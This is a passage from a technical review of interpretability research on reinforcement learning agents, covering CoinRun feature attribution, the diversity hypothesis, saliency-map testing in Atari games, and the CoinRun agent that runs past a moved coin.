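α runs from 0 (all activations in the layer set to zero) to 1 (the actual activations), ∇F is the list of gradients, and ⊙ means each activation is multiplied by its own average gradient. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the way and 0 afterwards, so the average is 0.25. Multiplying this by the activation of 4 gives the correct attribution of 1. In general, the attributions add up to V(x) − F(0), the difference between the actual value estimate and the estimate when the layer's activations are all zero. Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral with ten values of α.

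Applying the factorisation to these attributions instead of to the activity gave more relevant features, because it excludes features that are often active but have no effect. With four features, the factorisation separated buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. The researchers coloured each frame by feature so they could follow a whole attempt at a level and see which objects raised or lowered the value estimate.

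The display showed the cause of some mistakes. In one frame, the estimate dropped from 94% to 85% for a single time step because the agent's grey-blue character, crouching against a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw feature. In one example frame, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80% of the attribution. This concentration fits the idea that the agent recognises objects by a few pixels.

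Other attributions were harder to interpret. The buzzsaw feature sometimes raised the value estimate at one position and lowered it at the next. In the frame with the imaginary buzzsaw, most features had large positive and negative attributions at once, which the researchers could not explain. The method also passes through states that real frames may never produce, such as half the usual activity in every channel. Hilton and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by editing the weights to make the agent partly blind to buzzsaws.

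### More levels, more readable features

Interpretable features appeared only when the agent had trained on many levels. This led Hilton and colleagues to propose the diversity hypothesis: at a given level of abstraction, interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. The reasoning behind the "only if" is that an agent trained on too little variety can memorise, so it gains nothing from features that generalise. The "if" is looser, because an agent has no reason to learn a feature that is irrelevant to its task, however diverse the data.

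CoinRun suits an experiment on this because Cobbe and colleagues designed it to generate each level entirely from a seed number, so a researcher can fix exactly how many levels an agent trains on. Hilton and colleagues chose seven numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000, and trained two agents on each. They tested every agent on 10,000 attempts at levels drawn from the full range of the game. Two researchers independently rated eight features from each agent without being told how many levels it had trained on. They counted a feature as interpretable if it consistently focused on the same objects and its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table gives the average for each pair of agents.

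| Training levels | New levels completed | Interpretable, researcher 1 | Interpretable, researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 34% | 6% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 18% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 13% | 16% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 34% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 72% | 64% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 83% | 87% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 94% | 74% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so a failure to learn does not explain the differences between them. Agents trained on 100 levels appeared to have memorised how long each level takes. In one of these agents, the value estimate rose smoothly towards the end of the level, and the features behind that estimate responded mainly to irrelevant background objects.

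The two researchers' ratings of the same agent differed by 17 percentage points on average, and once by 44. This disagreement is too small to explain the overall rise from below 20% at 300 levels to above 80% at 30,000, but it could explain smaller changes, such as the fall between 100 and 1,000 levels.

Hilton and colleagues admit two further flaws. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen, because the value estimate rises more smoothly in agents that memorise. The researchers also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which can exaggerate it. They describe the results as primarily illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

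The rating rule also counts a detector for a particular background object as uninterpretable if it affects the value estimate, because background objects should be irrelevant, even though the detector may be easy to understand. Agents that memorise are the ones that use the background, so part of the link between interpretable features and success on new levels may come from this definition. Rating separately whether it is clear what a feature responds to and whether the feature should matter would show how much.

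The experiment also can't separate the effect of more diverse data from that of better performance on new levels. Training on more levels produced both, and either could make features readable. Studying an agent that generalises well after training on few levels, perhaps thanks to some other technique, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Later evidence on the hypothesis

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the experiment with different numbers of levels. Neel Nanda's list of open problems, *200 COP in MI: Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, names the CoinRun study as one of the two main attempts to reverse engineer reinforcement learning agents and suggests building on it, but later work has mostly addressed other questions.

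*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* is the closest in subject. Its five CoinRun agents all trained on 10 levels for a million steps, whereas Hilton and colleagues' agent trained for about two billion. Because the number of levels was fixed, comparing the five agents can't test the effect of level variety. The paper's evidence about "internal representations" also comes from separate networks trained to compress and rebuild the frames each agent saw. Sharp reconstructions from such a network show that the frames were easy to compress, but reveal little about the agent's own hidden layers.

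Some evidence from less varied games seems to count against the "only if" half. DuPlessie, in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, trained 24 agents on the Atari game Ms. Pacman, where the enemies' movements depend only on what the player does. A sparse autoencoder represented the 512 activations in one layer of each agent using at most 50 of 2,048 features at a time. Between 70% and 85% of the features never became active, but many of the others looked interpretable. The submarine unit in Seaquest is similar evidence, since Atari levels are not procedurally generated.

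Neither case refutes the hypothesis. DuPlessie judged interpretability by inspecting several features by hand, and made the game less predictable by forcing the agent to repeat its previous action a quarter of the time. The submarine also moves all over the screen and meets enemies in many arrangements, which may be enough diversity for the agent to learn a submarine detector. The hypothesis will stay hard to refute until someone finds a way to measure diversity without relying on whether interpretable features appear.

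### Objects in one layer

Nearly all the readable features in the CoinRun agent were in the third of its five convolutional layers. Earlier layers seemed mostly to contain memorised colour patterns, and later ones mixed several objects in ways the researchers found hard to decipher. Hilton and colleagues point out that this matches the game, which rearranges its objects at random but draws them from a few fixed images and follows a few simple rules.

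The clear "object layer" is also partly a result of choosing an architecture that was easy to interpret. The researchers started with 12 convolutional layers, which spread the object features over several layers and mixed them with less readable ones. Reducing the number to five concentrated the object features in one layer.

The object features provide some evidence of abstraction. They respond across thousands of new levels with different surroundings and arrangements of objects, and attribution suggests that the agent uses them sensibly. Convolution accounts for part of this generality, and shortcuts may account for some of it too. CoinRun has several kinds of enemy, but all of them leave a white trail, so a unit that responds to every kind may only be detecting the trail. The trail could also explain how an agent that sees a single frame can distinguish enemies moving left from those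 moving right. Coins always appeared at the end of the level, and a similar agent ran past the coin when other researchers moved it.

There is much less support for a hierarchy in which the agent builds objects from parts. The labelled features include the left edge of a box and its top left corner, but not a whole box. These partial features are in the same layer as the features for coins and buzzsaws, and no later layer contains a readable unit that combines them. The unreadable mixtures in later layers might still be compositional. For example, a unit might respond to an enemy beside a box because it receives input from the detectors for each. Top examples alone can't distinguish such a unit from one that has memorised the scene.

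Logical formulas can describe such mixtures. In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one unit of an agent that lands a spacecraft was active when the craft was very high or moving fast sideways. That agent receives its height and speed as numbers, so it doesn't have to build these concepts from pixels. As with image classifiers, the formula doesn't show that the network combines the concepts. For CoinRun, a more direct approach would be to read the weights from the third convolutional layer to the fourth, as Olah and colleagues did for the car detector, and check whether the later units combine the object features in consistent arrangements.

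## Why methods made for classifiers may fail on agents that act over time

Hilton and colleagues attribute the clouds of colour in their visualisations to how little CoinRun requires of an agent's vision, and their diversity hypothesis links readable features to varied training levels. Other explanations start from the differences between acting and classifying. An agent's actions change what it sees next, its play determines its training data, and it learns from rewards instead of labels. Some of these factors interfere with methods made for classifiers, but others also affect classifiers.

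### Causes that run through the game

In a classifier, activity in one layer causes activity in the next, so gradients can trace any unit's response back to the pixels. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft by Lee Sharkey and collaborators, argues that this is not enough for an agent, because an agent's actions also affect its later activity through the environment. If an agent presses a light switch, its visual units respond to the light, although no connection runs from the units that produced the action to the units that detect the light. The draft therefore describes the environment as an external memory. Its statistics are left blank, so it does not yet support this argument with results.

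The chain rule shows what gradient methods miss. Let h be the activity of a hidden unit, o the observation and a the action, with t marking the time step. If the earlier state of the game stays fixed, a small change in the unit's activity at time t − 1 affects its activity at time t by

dh_t/dh_{t−1} = ∂h_t/∂h_{t−1} + (∂h_t/∂o_t) × (∂o_t/∂a_{t−1}) × (∂a_{t−1}/∂h_{t−1})

The term before the plus sign is the path through the agent's own memory. The product after it is the path through the action and the game. Backpropagation can calculate ∂h_t/∂o_t, because that step lies inside the network. The missing derivative is ∂o_t/∂a_{t−1}, the effect of the action on the next frame. A game is normally an ordinary program that returns a frame and no derivatives. (Choosing one of several buttons isn't a smooth step either, but there are ways to pass approximate gradients through it.)

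A made-up agent shows how large the error can be. Suppose its memory is h_t = 0.5h_{t−1} + o_t, its action is a_{t−1} = 0.3h_{t−1}, and the game returns o_t = 2a_{t−1}. A change in h_{t−1} carries over to h_t with a factor of 0.5 through memory and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 through the game, for a total of 1.1. After ten steps, the real effect has grown to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, but gradients through the network alone give a shrinking effect of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001.

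The CoinRun agent that Hilton and colleagues studied has no memory, so its past actions can affect its present activity only through the game, for example through the two grey squares that show the character's speed.

This argument applies to explanations of behaviour over several steps. It doesn't explain why a single optimised image should fail, because the search for such an image needs only ∂h_t/∂o_t, which is as easy to calculate for an agent as for a classifier. A network that learned by imitating an expert, rather than from reward, would have the same problem as soon as it started to play. Researchers can measure the effect of an action without derivatives by saving the game, forcing a different action and comparing what follows. But they need a new run for every change, whereas one backward pass covers all the inputs at once.

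### An agent's play selects its frames

The frames an agent sees depend on its policy, whereas ImageNet contains the same photographs whichever classifier is run on it. Zhou and colleagues sample images using q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x)), where p(x) is the distribution of natural images. For an agent, p(x) becomes the distribution of frames that one policy visits. Top examples also come only from these frames. A CoinRun agent that fails one level in 200 is rarely about to die, so a unit that detects imminent death might have no top examples that show what it detects.

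A measurement by Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, shows how much the choice of frames can matter. Norton passed Breakout frames through convolutional layers with fixed random weights and calculated their offset, which is the distance of the average output from zero divided by the spread of the outputs:

offset = ‖mean‖ / √(total variance)

Six such networks had offsets between 2.8 and 3.1 on a mixture of frames from random and expert play. With the same weights, their offsets were between 13.0 and 18.5 on frames from random play alone.

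Classifiers and agents both depend on their training data, but only an agent's actions affect what that data contains. As the agent's policy changes during training, the set of frames that a researcher would regard as natural changes too. To compare two agents' features fairly, a researcher would have to show both agents the same frames, including some that neither would reach by itself.

### What suffices for control

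Reward doesn't train an agent to detect things that never affect what it should do. Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler, in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how little of its input an agent needs. They trained a network, deleted the 20% of weights closest to zero, reset the other weights to their starting values and trained again. Ten rounds of this leave about 11% of the weights.

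One of the games is a maze of 10 by 20 squares in which the agent collects coins while avoiding poison and two patrolling enemies. The procedure removed the enemy inputs for squares that the enemies can't reach. In a simplified version of Space Invaders, it kept information about enemy bullets only when they were one step away from the agent. In a simplified Breakout, it removed the bottom row of ball positions, because the game ends when the ball gets there. For balancing a pole on a cart, the pole's angle and turning speed were enough, without the cart's position or speed.

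An agent for that version of Space Invaders therefore only needs to detect bullets that are about to hit it, not bullets in general. A picture of this detector might look incomplete to someone who expects the human concept "bullet", even though the agent needs nothing more.

These networks were limited to few weights, however, and an ordinary agent with plenty of weights may keep more inputs. The selection also depended on the scale of the starting weights. Common ways of setting them give smaller weights to layers with many inputs, which then lose more of their connections. The same procedure also removed the outermost pixels for a classifier of handwritten digits, so discarding irrelevant inputs isn't specific to agents.

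Vischer and colleagues also compared agents with networks that learned to copy an expert's action probabilities on frames from the expert's own play. The imitators could lose more weights before their performance fell, both on two simple control tasks and on several simulated robots. The researchers argue that agents need extra weights because their data change as they explore. But imitators also receive a target probability for every action in every frame, which is much more detailed guidance than occasional reward, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The results don't support the idea that learning from reward produces simpler networks than imitation does.

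What suffices also depends on which output a feature contributes to. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that learned Procgen games with one network shared by the policy and the value function to agents with a separate network for each. It estimated the mutual information between each network's hidden activity and several facts about the game, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The table shows how separating the networks changed the mutual information in agents trained with proximal policy optimisation.

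| Information about | Policy network | Value network |
|---|---|---|
| which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| the value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| which action led from one frame to the next | +23% | −48% |
| whether two frames are successive | −96% | +324% |

The paper illustrates why the two jobs differ with an inspector on an assembly line who accepts or rejects parts. The attempt ends early if a defective part gets through. The policy needs only two abstract states, "accept" and "reject". The value function must track how many parts remain, which doesn't help determine whether the current part is defective. These are two of the types of abstraction described earlier, one preserving only the best action and the other preserving value.

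Garcin and colleagues also connect level information to generalisation. If I is the information about the level's identity in the policy's hidden activity, N is the number of training levels, and no state's value is larger than D/2 in size, they prove that

(reward on training levels) − (reward on all levels) ≤ √(2D²I/N)

With D = 2 and I = 2, the gap is at most 0.28 for 200 levels and at most 0.028 for 20,000 levels. A policy network that carried no information about the level would have no gap.

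This matters for the CoinRun pictures because Hilton and colleagues chose features by their effect on the value estimate, in a network that produced both the value estimate and the choice of action. Features that matter for choosing actions may look different. But mutual information only measures what information a network's activity carries, so the table doesn't show which information either network uses.

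The 37% increase for the policy network is puzzling, since nothing trained that network to estimate value. Garcin and colleagues attribute it to a change in the frames the agent encountered. The value estimate helps to determine which actions training reinforces, and the separate value network apparently led the agent to frames that contain more information about value. The share of this information that the policy network extracted did not change significantly. An agent can therefore seem to have learned a new feature when it has only started to visit different places.

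### Targets that move during training

The label of a photograph stays the same throughout training. In Q-learning, the method behind DQN, the target depends on the network's own estimates:

target = reward + γ × (highest estimated action value in the next state)

The network learns from estimates made by a slightly older copy of itself, which is called bootstrapping. These estimates change as the network learns. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) found that bootstrapping can reduce the variety of features in a network's last hidden layer.

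They measured variety by effective rank. The activity of d units in many states forms a table, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d measure the strength of the independent patterns in it. The effective rank is the smallest k for which

(σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99

Four units with singular values of 90, 9, 0.6 and 0.4 have an effective rank of 2. If all four were 25, the effective rank would be 4. In Atari agents that learned from a fixed collection of recorded play, the effective rank of a 512-unit layer often fell to between 20 and 100.

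Several experiments suggest that bootstrapping is the cause. The rank still fell when the network had four times as much recorded play to learn from, and when the researchers restarted it from scratch at every round of fitting. The rank did not collapse when the network learned from the rewards that actually followed each state.

Pictures of 512 such units would contain far fewer than 512 independent patterns. Low rank can also make maps of hidden activity misleading, because the network gives different states increasingly similar activity. This is abstraction only if the states share something that matters for the task, but the map can look the same either way. When the rank collapsed in these experiments, the network became worse at fitting its targets, so it was merging states that it needed to distinguish.

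Raising the rank does not always help. Kumar and colleagues added a penalty against low rank, and DQN improved on all 16 Atari games when it learned from a small set of recorded play. But when DQN collected its own data, the penalty lowered its median performance by 11.5%.

Individual units can also stop contributing. In 2023 Sokar and colleagues found that dormant units, whose average output is very small compared with the rest of their layer, accumulate as agents train. They proposed resetting these units so that the network could keep learning. *PRIME* (2026) cites evidence that agents trained with proximal policy optimisation also lose the ability to learn, and that several remedies designed for other algorithms don't work for them. Dormancy may not be the best sign of this loss. In *Stagnant Neuron* (2026), which studies agents that learn in teams, repair methods worked better when they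 selected units by a different criterion. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes a method that selects units by their gradients instead of their activity, and objects that such remedies don't explain why the loss occurs.

A unit that is inactive in every frame has no top examples. Optimisation may still produce an image for it, but the image would show a pattern that never occurs in play. Researchers should therefore check that a unit activates during play before interpreting its optimised image.

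Silent units also occur outside reinforcement learning. In Norton's November paper, a larger offset of the inputs from zero left fewer units live in game-playing agents, image classifiers and sparse autoencoders. Each unit divides the possible inputs into those that activate it and those that don't. If all the inputs lie close together and far from zero, a randomly placed boundary usually misses them, so the unit is active for all of them or none. Pong has a large offset because its background is bright and hardly changes. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every frame, the number of live units rose from 3–6 to 59–63 out of 64. Norton withdrew an earlier conclusion that the number of live units measures a game's complexity.

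### Good play with random filters

The Pong agents with random convolutional layers, described earlier, show that an agent can play well without learning any visual filters. Norton obtained a similar result in Breakout, where three such agents scored 221, 303 and 351 points, compared with 388 for an agent whose convolutional layers were also trained. The agents with random filters needed between 400 and 853 million steps. Their scores fell to 130, 26 and 26 when the game repeated their previous action a quarter of the time. The fully trained agent still scored 298, but it was the only one that had trained under that condition.

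These are very few agents, and many other random starting points failed. In one set of Pong experiments, only about 3 of 20 passed an early test. The November paper used six sets of random filters for each game, Pong and Breakout, mostly with one run per condition.

That paper also helps explain how random filters can be enough. Norton fitted a weighted sum of the filters' 3,136 outputs to the position of the ball and the heights of the paddles in Pong, and tested the fit on other frames. R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average, was between 0.83 and 0.99. The positions were therefore easy to read from the outputs of random filters, although no unit had learned to detect a ball.

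No agent with random filters reached a score of 18 in Pong within 50 million steps on ordinary screens. After Norton subtracted the average screen, all of them reached that score within 5 million steps, about as fast as agents with trained filters on ordinary screens. In Breakout, agents with random filters still averaged over 200 points less during training than agents with trained filters after the same change. Learned filters may therefore be unnecessary in one game and very useful in another.

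Other studies are less favourable to random filters. *Improving Computational Efficiency in Visual Reinforcement Learning via Stored Embeddings* (2021) describes them as ineffective, but found that trained convolutional layers settle early and can then be frozen while later layers keep learning. In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents with frozen layers trained without reward played better than ordinarily trained agents in three of four Atari games. Norton notes that, in the same study, random layers did much worse than trained ones.

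A high score is therefore not evidence that an agent's convolutional layers have learned concepts, or that any concepts they contain came from reward. In Norton's agents, the dense layers were still trained and may have formed concepts. Random filters can also support classification. In one set of Norton's tests, image classifiers with random convolutional layers reached a median accuracy of 93 to 96% on synthetic images. For both agents and classifiers, a useful control is to make the same pictures using a network with random weights. Rupprecht and colleagues cite earlier findings that even random networks can produce believable saliency maps.

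### Searching among generated game states

Rupprecht and colleagues' learned prior, described earlier, is a repair for optimised images that don't look like the game. They trained their generator to minimise

pixel error + η × (change in the agent's outputs)² + λ × (distance from a standard bell curve)

The last term keeps the 100 numbers that describe each frame within a known range, so the search can start from a random point and still produce a plausible frame.

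In the Pong test described earlier, weighting the pixel error towards areas that affect the agent's choice raised the score from −8 to 4, and adding the term for the agent's outputs restored the original score of 14. But a faint pattern that makes the agent respond correctly without showing a person where the ball is would also satisfy that term. A restored score doesn't guarantee that the picture shows what the agent normally responds to.

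The search can look for frames that excite one output, as ordinary activation maximisation does, but it can also look for whole situations. To find frames in which even the best action seems bad, the computer minimises a smooth version of the highest action value,

Σ qᵢ exp(βqᵢ) / Σ exp(βqᵢ)

where qᵢ is the value of action i. For two actions worth 1 and 3, this gives 2.76 with β = 1 and almost exactly 3 with β = 5. A similar formula for the lowest value finds frames in which every action seems good. Maximising the difference between the two finds critical moments, when one action seems very good and another very bad. In Kung Fu Master, this produced frames with enemies approaching from both sides.

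Rupprecht and colleagues trained an agent in a driving simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully. They then searched for situations to which the agent assigned low value. The resulting images contained red lights and other cars, but no people about to be hit. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned how serious hitting someone was. When they tested it among distracted pedestrians, it ran them over.

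The driving test confirmed the weakness, but the pictures alone could not have. The generator had learned from the agent's own driving among careful pedestrians, so it may have been unable to draw a person in front of the car. Images of danger would then lack pedestrians even if the agent treated hitting them as dangerous. As evidence that the generator could produce new frames, the researchers report that 73% of generated frames differed clearly from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels, but impossible frames would also pass this check.

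### A simulator that supplies the missing derivative

A generator of single frames can't show how an action affects later activity. *Saliency as causality* proposes also learning a simulator of CoinRun, with a recurrent network that carries information from one time step to the next and learns to predict what follows each action. The agent plays the simulated game with its weights fixed. The simulator's estimate of how the next frame depends on the action replaces the missing ∂o_t/∂a_{t−1}. Every step from one frame to the next then has a derivative, so gradients can pass back through both the agent and the game.

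The computer can then adjust the starting conditions to produce a whole sequence with a chosen property. *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, lists high or low value, value that rises or falls between the two halves of a sequence, particular series of actions, and strong or weak activity in one hidden unit. The draft reports that, even with the missing derivative supplied, sequences optimised for single units were mostly hard to interpret, while those optimised for directions across several units looked more meaningful.

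The researchers acknowledge in the draft that their simulator is imperfect. They had to make CoinRun's backgrounds black, and the simulated game sometimes continued after the agent reached the coin. They followed only the agent's most probable action at each step, so they left out its less probable actions. Another game, CaveFlyer, seemed too complex for a simulator of that size.

Small errors can also accumulate over a sequence. If a simulator has a 1% chance of an important mistake at each step, the chance of at least one in 50 steps is about 39%. Searching makes this worse, because it may find sequences that score highly only due to simulator errors.

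Even a simulator that predicts frames well can have misleading derivatives. Suppose that the character clears a buzzsaw if its jump strength a is at least 0.5 and dies otherwise. The real outcome changes abruptly, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at 0.5, where it doesn't exist. A simulator might replace the jump with the smooth curve

1 / (1 + exp(−k(a − 0.5)))

With k = 10 or k = 40, the curve is within 1% of the right answer at a = 0 and a = 1, but its slope at a = 0.5 is k/4, which is 2.5 for k = 10 and 10 for k = 40. Two simulators that predict nearly the same outcomes at a = 0 and a = 1 can therefore give estimates of how much the jump mattered that differ by a factor of four. A researcher can check such an estimate by recreating the situation in the real game, changing the jump and seeing whether the character survives.

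## Changing the game to test what a picture claims

A picture suggests what an agent responds to, and changing the game can test whether that is right. If an agent uses a concept of a coin to decide where to go, moving the coin should change the agent's route, but recolouring it should not. Deleting the coin should remove the agent's reason to go there. If these predictions fail, the picture may be misleading. Many of these experiments began with saliency maps.

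### Blurring part of a frame

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make a saliency map by blurring a small area of a frame and measuring how much the agent's outputs change. The altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. M is a mask that is highest at the chosen point and falls to nearly zero about 15 pixels away. Where M is 0.5, a pixel with brightness 1 in the original and 0.2 in the blurred copy becomes 0.6. In Pong, blurring the ball makes its position less certain without adding the sharp edges that a grey square would.

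The policy first gives each action a number and then converts the numbers into probabilities. If z and z′ list these numbers for the original and altered frames, the saliency of the chosen point is

S = ½ ‖z − z′‖²

or half the sum of the squared changes. The researchers repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction. They make a second map in the same way from the value estimate.

A salient point doesn't necessarily affect what the agent does. Suppose an agent's scores for three actions change from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The saliency is 1, and the agent no longer prefers any action. If the scores change to (3, 2, 1) instead, the saliency is 1.5, but the action probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between the scores. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) describes a similar ambiguity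 in agents such as DQN, whose outputs combine how good the situation is with how good each action is.

Greydanus and colleagues checked their saliency method on a case where they knew the answer. They added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that showed which action a strong agent was most likely to take, and trained networks to copy that agent. Control networks learned the same task with random hints, so they had to use the rest of the screen. All the networks played at or above human level. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games.

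In a survey, 31 students watched a hint-using network and a control network play Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The number who judged the control network more robust rose from 11 without the maps to 18 with them, and 21 students who saw the maps said that the other network mainly used the hint pixels. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so seeing the networks play a second time could have helped, but those who changed their minds generally mentioned the hint pixels.

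The hints were an easy case because they were in a fixed place away from everything else, but the maps of ordinary agents were harder to interpret. A Pong agent that won over 95% of its games seemed sensitive to little besides its own paddle as the ball approached. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that beat this particular opponent. Watching it play a different opponent would test that explanation.

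### Turning saliency maps into hypotheses

Such tests were rare. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents using saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. One was Rupprecht and colleagues' observation that their Seaquest agent mostly died of suffocation. Another concerned a Ms. Pacman agent that seemed to have memorised its route. When researchers put an extra pellet next to the route, the agent kept to the route and did not collect it.

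Some claims were too vague to test, such as the one in *Graying the Black Box* that the Seaquest agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating claims in a fixed form that names the salient objects, the representation their salience implies the agent has learned, and the behaviour that results from that representation.

They also recommend changing the state of the game rather than its pixels. Blurring can produce a frame that would never appear in the game, and the network may respond to it unpredictably. Reflecting a whole Breakout screen produces an ordinary-looking frame and preserves the relation between ball, paddle and bricks. But a change to the game can affect more than intended, as when moving the player's character changes its distance from every enemy.

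Atrey and colleagues tested three hypotheses using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters set every part of the game's state. In Breakout, the gap in the bricks was highly salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If so, the gap should stay salient wherever it is. When the researchers shifted the bricks, saliency around the gap became weaker on the left and stronger on the right. When they mirrored the whole screen, the saliency map did not flip with it.

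In Amidar, the player has to travel along every passage while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, perhaps because the agent used it to guide its route. The researchers reset the displayed score at intervals, randomised it, held it fixed or made it count down. The agent's rewards changed in all four cases, typically because it died early, so it depended on the display. Some changes harmed play much more than others, but the score's saliency followed almost the same course in every case. Across three kinds of saliency map, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was never above 0.29.

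Enemies in Amidar also looked more salient when they were close to the player. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the blur-based maps somewhat supported this impression, with correlations between saliency and distance of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations were between −0.13 and 0.13, with no consistent direction. Something other than distance therefore seems to have caused most of the original pattern.

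These experiments mainly tested the maps, with one agent per game. In Breakout, Atrey and colleagues measured saliency around the moved tunnel but did not measure where the agent sent the ball. An agent could aim equally well at the tunnel in either position and still produce different maps. The results therefore show that the map was poor evidence for tunnel-aiming, but they leave open whether the agent aimed at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore ideas and experiments to confirm them.

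### The coin that the agent ran past

The CoinRun agent is the clearest case in which a picture and a test of behaviour seem to conflict. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their own agents ran past it to the end of the level, and so did the agent that Hilton and colleagues had published. *Understanding RL Vision* had reported that a coin feature in that agent raised its value estimate, which would naturally suggest that the agent was trying to reach the coin.

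An agent that ignores the coin will still collect it sometimes, because the coin may be in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in *CoinRun*. They trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down collected it in 55.50%. The 3.6 percentage point difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding enemies and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

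The coin may still have had some influence. Langosco and colleagues' trained agents missed the coin less often than a policy for which the coin is invisible. How much is left to explain therefore depends on the baseline, though neither baseline suggests that the agents were seeking the coin.

The failure depends on what the training levels have in common. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents missed it much less often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins throughout the level. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses this contrast to define intention by behaviour. By this definition, an agent intended to get the coin only if it would act differently when the coin was guaranteed. The ordinary agent would still run to the end,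 so it did not intend to get the coin, whereas an agent trained with varied coin positions did.

### Attribution in the altered game

The team that moved the coin also applied the methods of *Understanding RL Vision* to the altered game. The coin generally no longer had positive attribution. In ordinary levels, one feature clearly picked out coins. In the altered levels, several features had coins among their top examples, often together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. During one attempt at a level, the value estimate rose far more as the agent approached the end wall than near the coin.

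Langosco and colleagues then tested whether the policy and the value estimate depended on the same thing by letting the agent walk through the end wall. The value estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been during training. If the policy had followed the value estimate, the agent would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the value estimate depended on the wall.

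Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but questioned the attribution results. The published agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from a later version without the grey speed squares, so the coin's position was not the only unfamiliar thing in the frames.

Hilton also objected that the team chose features by searching for the most important directions in the altered game. A coin direction could have persisted there with a weaker effect on the value estimate, and the team would then have missed it. The team could have avoided this problem by selecting the directions in the ordinary game and calculating their attribution in the altered one.

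Even a real fall in attribution has two possible causes. Suppose a coin feature has an activity of 4 and an effect of 0.5 per unit in ordinary levels, so it adds 2 points to the value estimate, but it adds only 0.5 points after the coin has moved. Its activity may have fallen to 1 because the earlier layers detect the coin less well. Or its activity may still be 4, but its effect per unit may have fallen to 0.125 because the later layers make less use of it. Hilton expected a mixture of the two and suggested measuring them separately.

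Finally, Hilton argued that top examples exaggerate whatever appears in the most extreme cases. For example, the feature that the original study labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" often responds to platforms without buzzsaws, although all its top examples contain a buzzsaw. Similarly, a feature that gives coins only a small weight may still have coins in most of its top examples. The coins in several features' top examples are therefore weak evidence that the coin feature had split into several.

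### Detecting a coin without pursuing it

The agent can ignore moved coins even though its network has a coin feature. Attribution showed what affected the value estimate in ordinary levels, while moving the coin tested what guided the policy in altered ones. In ordinary levels, a visible coin means that the reward is near, so detecting it helps the network estimate value. The policy doesn't need to detect the coin, because moving right always leads to it. The agent also doesn't use its value estimate to choose actions, so a feature can raise that estimate without making the agent move towards the coin.

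It is less certain that the network detects coins in general. The feature may depend on a wall beside the coin, as there was throughout training and in the false alarm described earlier.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found indirect evidence that a late layer of a similar agent does not represent coins. In levels with moved coins, they trained a second network to decide at each step whether to use the agent's action or ask an expert agent for help. One version of this network received the game image, and another received only the activity of the agent's second-to-last layer.

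| What the second network received | Asked for help, coin present | Asked for help, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Activity of the agent's late layer | 6.1% | 13.4% |

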